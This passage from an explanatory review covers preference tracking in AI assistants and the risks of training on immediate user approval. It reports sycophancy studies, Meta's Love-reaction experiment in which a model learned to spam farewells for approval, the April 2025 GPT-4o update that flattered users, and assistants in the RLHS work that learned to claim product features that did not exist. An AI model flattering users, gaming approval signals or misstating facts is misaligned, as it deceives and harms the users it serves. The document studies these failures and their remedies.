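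A moving average has two further weaknesses. It counts observations but ignores the time between them, so with α at 0.1, ten requests in one afternoon would cut the influence of everything Ana did before by about 65%. It also blends contexts. If she wants short comments on wording and long ones on structure, and asks for both equally often, the estimate settles near 0.5, which is wrong for both.

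*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) deals with both problems by sorting what a system stores into three layers that fade at different rates. With the paper's settings, the basic half-life is about 69 days for stable preferences, a week for preferences tied to a context or project, and a day and a half for passing goals. When the system learned these rates instead, they drifted towards a single value and the system followed fewer genuine changes.

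When a remark contradicts a stored preference, their system can keep the old entry, narrow it to a context, replace it, add a new one, or ask the user. These options closely match the four explanations for Ana's complaint. The system can also set the remark aside for about two weeks and discard it if nothing confirms it. Ana would send about three drafts in that time.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations containing genuine changes and misleading remarks, such as sarcasm, typos and weak hints. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the genuine changes but accepted 41.2% of the misleading remarks. Their own system followed 83.5% and accepted 8.9%. When the user's wishes depended on context, their system correctly narrowed the old entry in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a memory that replaces whatever a new statement contradicts. A simpler system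 trained on the same labelled examples came close, following 82.1% of the genuine changes and accepting 12.4% of the misleading remarks, so most of the improvement probably came from the examples rather than the layers.

### Combining a fast and a slow average

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, run two averages side by side. After each exchange, their method records five features of the conversation: tone, emotion, length, formality and density of information. For each feature, it calculates a plain average over the last few exchanges, which reacts quickly, and an exponential moving average, which reacts slowly. It then mixes them:

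estimate = λ × fast average + (1 - λ) × slow average

Suppose Ana's recent comments average 0.7 on a length scale from 0 to 1, her slow average is 0.3, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 0.5, so the method adds an instruction to write at moderate length. It also divides the gap between the two averages, 0.4, by a measure of how much they normally vary. If the result passes a threshold, the method treats the gap as a change of preference and can rewrite the instruction or reorganise its memory.

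Sun and colleagues added this to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of 50 long conversations with questions about what was said. They scored answers by F1, which measures agreement with a reference answer, and by a simpler measure of shared words. On questions about time, both scores rose in every comparison. The strongest memory system, A-MEM, went from 17.6 to 23.2 on F1 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On other questions, the shared-word score rose, but F1 changed little and in one case fell from 7.6 to 6.0.

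On questions about time, A-MEM's mean over the two scores was 22.4 with the complete method, 15.4 without the fast average and 14.1 without the slow one, which supports using both averages. But a fixed description of the user's style, taken from the first five exchanges, raised A-MEM's mean from 16.1 to 19.5, so just over half of the complete method's gain didn't depend on tracking any change.

LoCoMo's questions mainly test memory for facts, so a higher score doesn't show that the method identified anyone's preferences. The method also measures length and density from the assistant's own replies. If the assistant starts writing longer comments for a reason unrelated to Ana's preferences, the estimate of her preferred length will still rise, and the next instruction will be to write even longer ones.

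Sun and colleagues also wrote a five-turn conversation to demonstrate the method. The user enjoys short jokes, then announces a serious task and asks for more detail. The method detects a change at once, and ten human raters scored its responses 4.5 out of 5 for fit, compared with 2.2 without it. But the user has changed tasks and may still like short jokes. A change signal based on averages can't distinguish a change of task from a change of taste, because it measures only how far recent behaviour is from older behaviour.

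### Asking first and correcting afterwards

Liang and colleagues, whose example of Kate and her drinks appeared earlier, rely on what the user says instead of on averages. Their framework, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), has three steps. First, the system searches its notes about the user, and if the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks a question and stores the answer. Second, it acts on the request, using the notes and any answer. Third, if the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains personal information. If so, the system merges it into the most similar note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

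Two propositions explain why the system needs to learn both before and after acting. The first is the earlier result about changing preferences. Over T interactions with at most K changes, errors grow with T if the system ignores corrections but stay within K if it learns from them. To prove that errors grow with T, Liang and colleagues place a single change at a random moment. Even if a system that ignores corrections knew what the new preference would be, but not when it would arrive, it would be wrong in at least about T/4 interactions on average, which is ten of Ana's forty drafts.

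The second proposition covers fixed preferences that the system doesn't yet know. Let γ be the share of interactions in which even the best guess has a substantial chance of being wrong. A system that never asks makes errors in proportion to γT. If it asks k questions with m possible answers each, the errors on those interactions fall to at most γT/m^k. Together, the two propositions give a bound on the expected number of errors:

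expected errors = O(K + γT/m^k)

The O means "at most in proportion to". Suppose Ana changes her mind once and half of her forty drafts are ambiguous. With one yes-or-no question per ambiguous draft, the bound is about 1 + 20/2 = 11 errors, and with two questions it is about 6. The formula doesn't include the burden of asking. Making the second term negligible takes about log_m T questions per ambiguous draft, which here is six yes-or-no questions.

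The bound rests on strong assumptions. Answers must be truthful and free of mistakes, and each must divide the remaining probability of error by m. Every error must lead to a correction that reveals the right action, and preferences must stay constant between sudden changes. The first proposition also assumes that the system never doubts a stored preference and so never asks about it. A system could instead ask Ana at every tenth draft whether she still likes short comments. It would then make at most about ten errors per change without using any corrections, though corrections reveal a change faster.

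Liang and colleagues tested the framework with simulated users. In the object-handling tasks, a robot had to choose an item or a place to put it for 40 users, with 30 tasks each per phase. In the shopping tasks, the system chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users with 45 tasks each. In phase 1 it learned each user's preferences, and in phase 2 it acted on new tasks without feedback. In phase 3 the preferences changed while the tasks from phase 1 stayed the same, and phase 4 was another test without feedback. With GPT-4o, the systems completed the following shares of test tasks correctly:

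| System | Handling, before change | Handling, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In object handling, the system that only asked did worse after the change than a system with no memory. As with Kate's drinks, its outdated notes gave it no reason to ask. In shopping, however, the same system improved from 34.4% to 56.0%, possibly because each product had several features, so the system still found gaps in its notes to ask about.

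Asking added little once the system learned from corrections. After users' preferences changed, asking added half a point in object handling, which is within the margin of error, and 3.4 points in shopping. It helped mainly at the start, by preventing errors with users the system didn't know. With the newer GPT-4.1 as the agent, the full framework reached 78.8% in object handling after the change, and asking added 1.7 points.

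The best GPT-4o system still got about 30% of tasks wrong after relearning, many more than the one error per change one might expect from the theory. When a simulated user changed their mind, a whole set of rules reversed. For example, someone who used to want herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and someone who stored things on high shelves for hygiene now wanted low ones for convenience. Each correction fixes only one rule, so K has to count every rule that changes.

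### What happens when the assumptions fail?

Many users don't correct errors. If Ana corrects each error with probability c, independently of the others, the system makes 1/c errors on average before it detects a change, and the first term of the bound grows from K to K/c. If c is 0.1, the system makes ten errors per change. If she corrected errors only through ratings, and gave them as rarely as the developers at Google, who rated 0.6% of exchanges, the system would make about 170 errors per change, over four times as many as she has drafts. If the system also treats her silence as approval, each uncorrected error strengthens the outdated note, which makes the problem worse.

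Gradual drift causes a different problem. Suppose the length Ana prefers grows steadily from 100 words in January to 300 in June, or five words per draft. If each small step counts as a change, K is 40 and the bound allows an error on every draft. In practice, she may never complain, since no comment is much worse than the one before. A moving average suits this case better if her reactions show roughly what length she wanted. It lags behind a steady trend by (1 - α)/α steps, which here is 45 words when α is 0.1 and about 12 words when α is 0.3.

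A correction can also come from a passing mood. Suppose Ana is anxious about eight scattered drafts and wants longer comments only on those, and she also changes her mind for good once. A system that updates after every correction makes two errors per mood, one when it begins and one after it passes, and one error for the lasting change, for a total of 17. A system that waits for two matching corrections in a row makes one error per mood and two for the lasting change, for a total of 10. Waiting avoids one error per mood but adds one per lasting change, so it helps only when moods are more common than lasting changes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

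When Ana complains in April, the assistant could write a longer comment at once and ask whether she wants more detail only for this essay or from now on. Hossain and colleagues prove that asking is worthwhile when the burden of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the chance of error without asking. For example, the assistant should ask if it would otherwise be wrong 40% of the time, her answer is wrong 10% of the time, and the burden of the question is equivalent to a 5% chance of error.

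Ana's answer about the future may be less reliable than her answer about this essay. Li and colleagues cite research on projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If Ana is anxious when she says she wants long comments from now on, the assistant can follow her request immediately but should check again after a few drafts written when she is calmer, before deleting the old note.

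## Why immediate approval can mislead

An assistant could follow every change in what Ana approves of and still give her comments that she later wishes she hadn't received, and more approvals would not correct this. The argument that training on approval makes matters worse has four steps:

1. People react to a response before they know its consequences.
2. Some features of a response raise approval without serving the user.
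3. Training on approval strengthens those features.
4. A system trained on approval can therefore gain approval while serving its users worse.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. Training might also strengthen useful features, and users might still be better off overall. The importance of the argument therefore depends on the size of each effect.

### Rating a response before the results are in

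Ana rated the comment on her essay in March, two months before the magazine rejected the essay. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on preferences works well when people can judge success at once, for example by checking whether code runs. They expect it to work badly for advice on relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* of cancer specialists who became more productive when they started using AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. A specialist who rated the system in the first month could have reported only the productivity gain. Denton and colleagues add that training methods are not the only cause of such harms.

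However, people can anticipate consequences. If editors have rejected Ana's essays before, she may rate comments with the next editor in mind. Her rating is then a forecast, which may be accurate. The argument that immediate approval misleads works only if early ratings are wrong in a consistent direction.

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence that they are. Its researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases of any given kind. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations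 about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

When a conversation contained signs that users had already acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't theirs, the share of positive ratings was well below average. These users often expressed regret, for instance after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. But when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average. Most of these users in the December conversations still held the belief.

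Ratings can therefore reflect consequences if the user has seen and recognised them. Waiting longer would have helped the users with false beliefs only if they had discovered their mistake. The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. The low ratings from users who expressed regret are also unsurprising, because the researchers used regret as one sign of harm.

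### Agreement that people rate highly

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied one form of it, in which a model takes the user's side about something the user has done. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts in another set, which included lying and forging a signature.

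Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale.

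| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

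Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

Neither the reply's tone nor its label changed how much it affected people's judgement of the conflict, so making an assistant sound less gushing probably wouldn't help if it still took the user's side. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and users can't mark a response down for flattery they haven't noticed. Stanford (2026) suggests that people fail to notice sycophancy because models tend to phrase it in neutral, academic language. For example, when one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied that his actions seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the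 relationship.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. Participants also answered straight after reading the replies, so we don't know whether they would have regretted the advice later.

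Another dispute concerns how often an assistant should agree with its user. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the methods of a study by Cheng and colleagues. They reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on the assistant's role, since people expect different amounts of agreement from an editor and a neutral adviser. Their study compared the models with strangers on Reddit who had no stake in the conflict, and the results held when they used paid online workers instead.

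The experiments with imagined conflicts most clearly support the second step. Most outside judges thought the person was in the wrong, yet participants gave higher ratings to the reply that told them they were right.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose Ana is equally likely to get an agreeable comment or a critical one, and would choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable comment scores 0.41 higher. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during RLHF, the best compromise between a high score and a low penalty is

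new odds = old odds × exp((r_agreeable - r_critical)/β)

With β at 1, training raises the odds of an agreeable comment from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so Ana gets one 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it raises the odds to about 58:1, so she gets one 98% of the time. Training can therefore make the assistant almost always do something that the ratings only slightly favor.

The same formula makes agreement rarer if critical comments score higher. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that training amplifies sycophancy when the model's agreeable responses already tend to earn higher rewards. It concludes that no amount of preference data can eliminate the problem, but developers can change the training method. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that prevents agreement from increasing during training while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training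 would produce.

There is also evidence that a reward model need not favour such responses. In *Who's in Charge?*, the researchers used a language model to help write 360 conversations, each inviting an assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 responses to each, and the researchers used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best response from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering responses among those picked stayed roughly the same as the samples grew. It would have risen if the reward model had favoured them, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

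Some responses that counted as disempowering may also have been good. In one conversation, a tired and hungry user with a report due asked the assistant to decide what they should do. The reward model gave 0.84 to a response that told them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes, and -0.14 to one that offered much the same advice but handed the decision back. The user had asked for a decision, so the first response probably served them at least as well.

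### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested the effect of training on approval with real users. The measure of approval was the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Love reactions are most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot, and users often give them as a friendly way to end a conversation.

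Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlates with whether people come back. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent. Users whose share of messages with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would make that about 31.6%. The same 10-point difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. People who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more, so the correlation doesn't show that better responses brought them back.

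The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a Love reaction. The model scored a message that had received a reaction higher than one that hadn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

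Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which differed only in the weight on Love reactions. Each version also learned from two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). In a live test, they randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

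| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

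Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. So the losses were real but fairly small on average. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions.

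The aggressive version also began to overuse goodbyes such as "bye, sending love!" because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a Love reaction in the training data. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In these farewells, the model clearly learned something that earns approval without helping anyone, but they explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" continued to receive twice as many reactions, the extra farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where cheerfulness may be part of what people want.

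The experiment therefore supports the third step more strongly than the conclusion. Because assignment was random, the experiment shows that training on approval changed the model's behaviour and increased the approval it received. It shows that users were worse off only to the extent that the annotators' standards for helpfulness and safety reflect users' interests.

It doesn't show that they were better off either, and the correlation with retention adds little evidence that they were. Even if Love reactions caused people to return, an increase in those reactions from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

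### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

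OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

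A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a developer scores comments on Ana's essay by

total = usefulness + w × approval

Suppose a comment's score is its usefulness plus w times its approval. A critical comment has a usefulness of 4 and an approval of 3, and a flattering one has a usefulness of 1 and an approval of 5. When w is 1, the critical comment scores higher, 7 to 6. Suppose two changes to the training each raise w by 0.3. With either change alone, the critical comment still scores higher, 7.9 to 7.5. With both, the flattering comment scores higher, 9.0 to 8.8. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would not see the reversal. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, so this example illustrates its explanation but doesn't confirm it.

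OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

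An A/B test that measures approval can't detect a fault that raises approval. Observing users for longer might not have helped either, because users of the new version were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

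OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems in the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities. That choice helps people with different tastes, but it doesn't protect someone who would choose to be flattered.

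It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still regards the ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views fit the incident, because OpenAI could have avoided the problem either by leaving out the ratings or by protecting its main reward signal.

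Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer sycophantic models and return to them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so companies will sometimes act against measures of user preference. But the flattery in that update was obvious enough for people to notice, while participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly did not notice when a model was flattering them.

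### Reasons to keep using approval

Approval still has some value as evidence. Han and colleagues generally found a positive correlation between Love reactions and helpfulness, and users also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. An assistant that ignored Ana's reactions would lose fairly reliable evidence about faults she can see at once, such as excessive length.

Paid annotators often judge responses in place of users, but their judgements also have faults. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* cites an earlier study in which annotators chose sycophantic responses over correct ones at significant rates. An annotator who compares two comments on Ana's essay also never learns whether a magazine accepted it.

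Developers can use approval alongside other measures and limit its influence. Meta's moderate version produced about a third of the aggressive version's gain in Love reactions and a little over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, but safety suffered just as much. Han and colleagues suggest going further and rewarding approval only when a response is helpful enough. In the example of Ana's essay, the developer could reject any comment with a usefulness below 3 and then choose the remaining comment with the highest approval. This would exclude the flattering comment whatever the value of w.

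Approval would even help if the model could write a comment that was both kind and candid. If such a comment had a usefulness of 4 and an approval of 4.5, it would beat the blunt comment at any positive w and the flattering one until w reached 6. Training on approval would then teach the assistant to deliver criticism more kindly. How much users lose from such training therefore depends partly on whether the model can write responses that are both pleasing and useful.

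All these remedies require a measure of usefulness that doesn't come from immediate approval. Developers can provide one when training a model for everybody, but an assistant that keeps adapting to one person may have only that person's reactions. The memory system by Hao and colleagues, for example, treats "thanks" as a reward even if the assistant's comment left out something important. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

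Sycophancy towards one person is also harder to detect. OpenAI noticed its mistake within three days of starting to release the same model to its users. If an assistant slowly learned to flatter only Ana, its average scores would hardly change, and she might well not complain.

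## Judging responses by later outcomes

An assistant could avoid some of these errors by waiting to see how its responses turn out. But "long-term feedback" can mean many momentary reactions collected over months, later behaviour such as coming back, or a later judgement or measured benefit. Suppose Ana could live through the same six months twice, once with an encouraging assistant and once with a blunt one, and submitted six essays each time:

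| | Encouraging assistant | Blunt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary reactions | She thanks it for 36 of 40 comments | She thanks it for 15 of 40 comments |
| Later behaviour | She still uses it every week in June | She stops in May, because she can now find the gaps herself |
| Later judgement | She wishes it had warned her about the gaps | She is glad it was hard on her |
| Measured benefit | Magazines accept one essay | Magazines accept three essays |

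A developer who counts thanks or visits would choose the encouraging assistant, but one who asks Ana in June or counts acceptances would choose the blunt one. Ana stopped using the blunt assistant because it had worked, but the usage log wouldn't show that. Her later judgement can also differ from the measured benefit. A magazine may reject a good essay because it has just published a similar one, and Ana may then unfairly blame the assistant's comments.

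### Why people return to what they do not value

Returning to a service seems to be better evidence than clicking a heart, because by then people have had time to find out whether the service is any good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine such evidence with a mathematical model of someone using a feed of posts or videos. They compare the feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may eat nearly all the chips and still hope the host won't refill the bowl, but a host who judges only by what guests eat will refill it.

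In the model, two processes control what the user does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so these are close to considered preferences.

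The average benefit and length of a visit are

benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

Here v is the average value of an item to system 2, and W is the value of what the user could be doing instead. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, and the item makes system 1 want to continue with probability p. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The second covers the items the user goes through after that, which bring no value, and the user gives up W for each one.

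Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more "moreish", which raises p, or makes it interesting for longer, which raises q:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
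| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot tell the last two rows apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, visits are longest at the point where the benefit has fallen to zero. If p rises any further, system 2 expects a loss and the user quits altogether, so the platform would see use grow steadily and then stop without warning.

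Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. If raising p also makes each item more valuable, say by 0.4 × p, the user does best when p is 0.5 and a visit is worth 6. But visits are longest when p is about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero.

The platform in the model fails even though its only objective is to benefit its users, because it infers that benefit from how much they use it.

### Retention as a target

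Retention, the share of users who come back, is better evidence in this model than the length of a visit, because system 2 decides whether to visit. People who keep coming back must expect some benefit. But a returning user who gains 0.1 per visit counts the same as one who gains 7.5, so a developer who maximises retention has no reason to prefer the larger gain.

Retention is also only as reliable as the user's own assessment. Someone who opens an app out of habit, or who hasn't noticed that an assistant flatters them, may return to something that leaves them worse off. The model also assumes that the content doesn't adapt to the user over time, but a personalised assistant's responses do.

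Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video sites and social media, have already gone through a similar change of target. Denton and colleagues write that early systems were optimised for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms then realised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by retention or sustained engagement. According to Denton and colleagues, these measures often fail to address harms such as addiction and weakened relationships, and may make them worse. Some platforms have since asked users directly about their well-being. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

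Meta's use of Love reactions, which the company justified partly by their correlation with retention, has the same weakness. Anderson and colleagues also point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. A sudden drop in Ana's visits could still be a good reason to ask her what happened.

### Hindsight simulation

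A developer could instead ask people to judge a response after seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it can be unethical if some of the advice is bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences in *RLHS*. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is separate from the PAHF framework described earlier.

It rests on a distinction between two estimates of how much a conversation will benefit the user:

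foresight value = expected benefit if the world is as the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit if the world is as a separate model predicts

In ordinary RLHF, people rate a response by how well they expect it to turn out, and the response has just influenced that expectation. An assistant can earn a higher rating by making them more optimistic. In hindsight simulation, the expectations come from a world model, in this case a language model that predicts what happens after the user acts. If developers keep the assistant's claims out of the world model's input, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

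Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot falsely says that a particular television has it. The customer is now 90% sure that it does. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one -1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. The world model uses the television's specifications, so it gives a hindsight value of -1. Making the customer even surer would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

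Liang and colleagues train the assistant in five steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to two versions of the service.
2. After each conversation, the customer picks one of three options or none.
3. The world model shows the customer what came of the choice.
4. The customer says which service was better.
5. A standard training method makes the assistant more likely to respond like the preferred service.

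They compared this with training on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and served as the world model, and the assistants were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each task used 10,000 training comparisons.

The tasks were shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, such as screen resolution or a gluten-free menu. Only the assistant could see all of them, so the customer had to ask. A customer who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice failed their requirement scored -1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,600 when a suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.63.

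With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from -1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO is direct preference optimisation, described earlier.

| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | -0.71 |
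| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of -0.71 means that at least 71% of customers chose something that failed their requirement, which was worse for them than buying nothing. The assistant had learned to claim features that products didn't have and to play down their faults. Trained with hindsight, it told customers when no option met their requirement, but the benefit of 0.18 was only modestly better than buying nothing. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

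The effect also spread beyond the training task. On tests of whether models make things up, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on the shopping task with hindsight, but fell to 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave each a requirement for a product, and had each shop with one of two assistants. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

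| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost equal immediate ratings, as the first row shows, so those ratings could not have revealed the problem. Ratings before the outcome correlated with true benefit for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. Immediate approval may therefore be more informative once training no longer favors inflating it.

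### How far can a simulated outcome be trusted?

A separate world model can still make wrong predictions, even though the assistant can't influence them. If it always underestimates how much people learn from criticism, training will produce an assistant that criticizes too little. Replacing the large world model with the assistant's own small one reduced the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12, which suggests that moderate inaccuracy is tolerable in the shopping task. But that task is unusually easy to simulate, because the outcome is a fact about a product that anyone can check in its specifications.

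For a comment on Ana's essay, the world model would have to predict how she revises the essay, how an editor responds, and whether the comment puts her off writing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query may not capture processes with several stages. They also prove that judgements made with hindsight approach ideal ones as the period covered grows. The remaining error is at most

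γ^(N+1) × (r_max - r_min)/(1 - γ)

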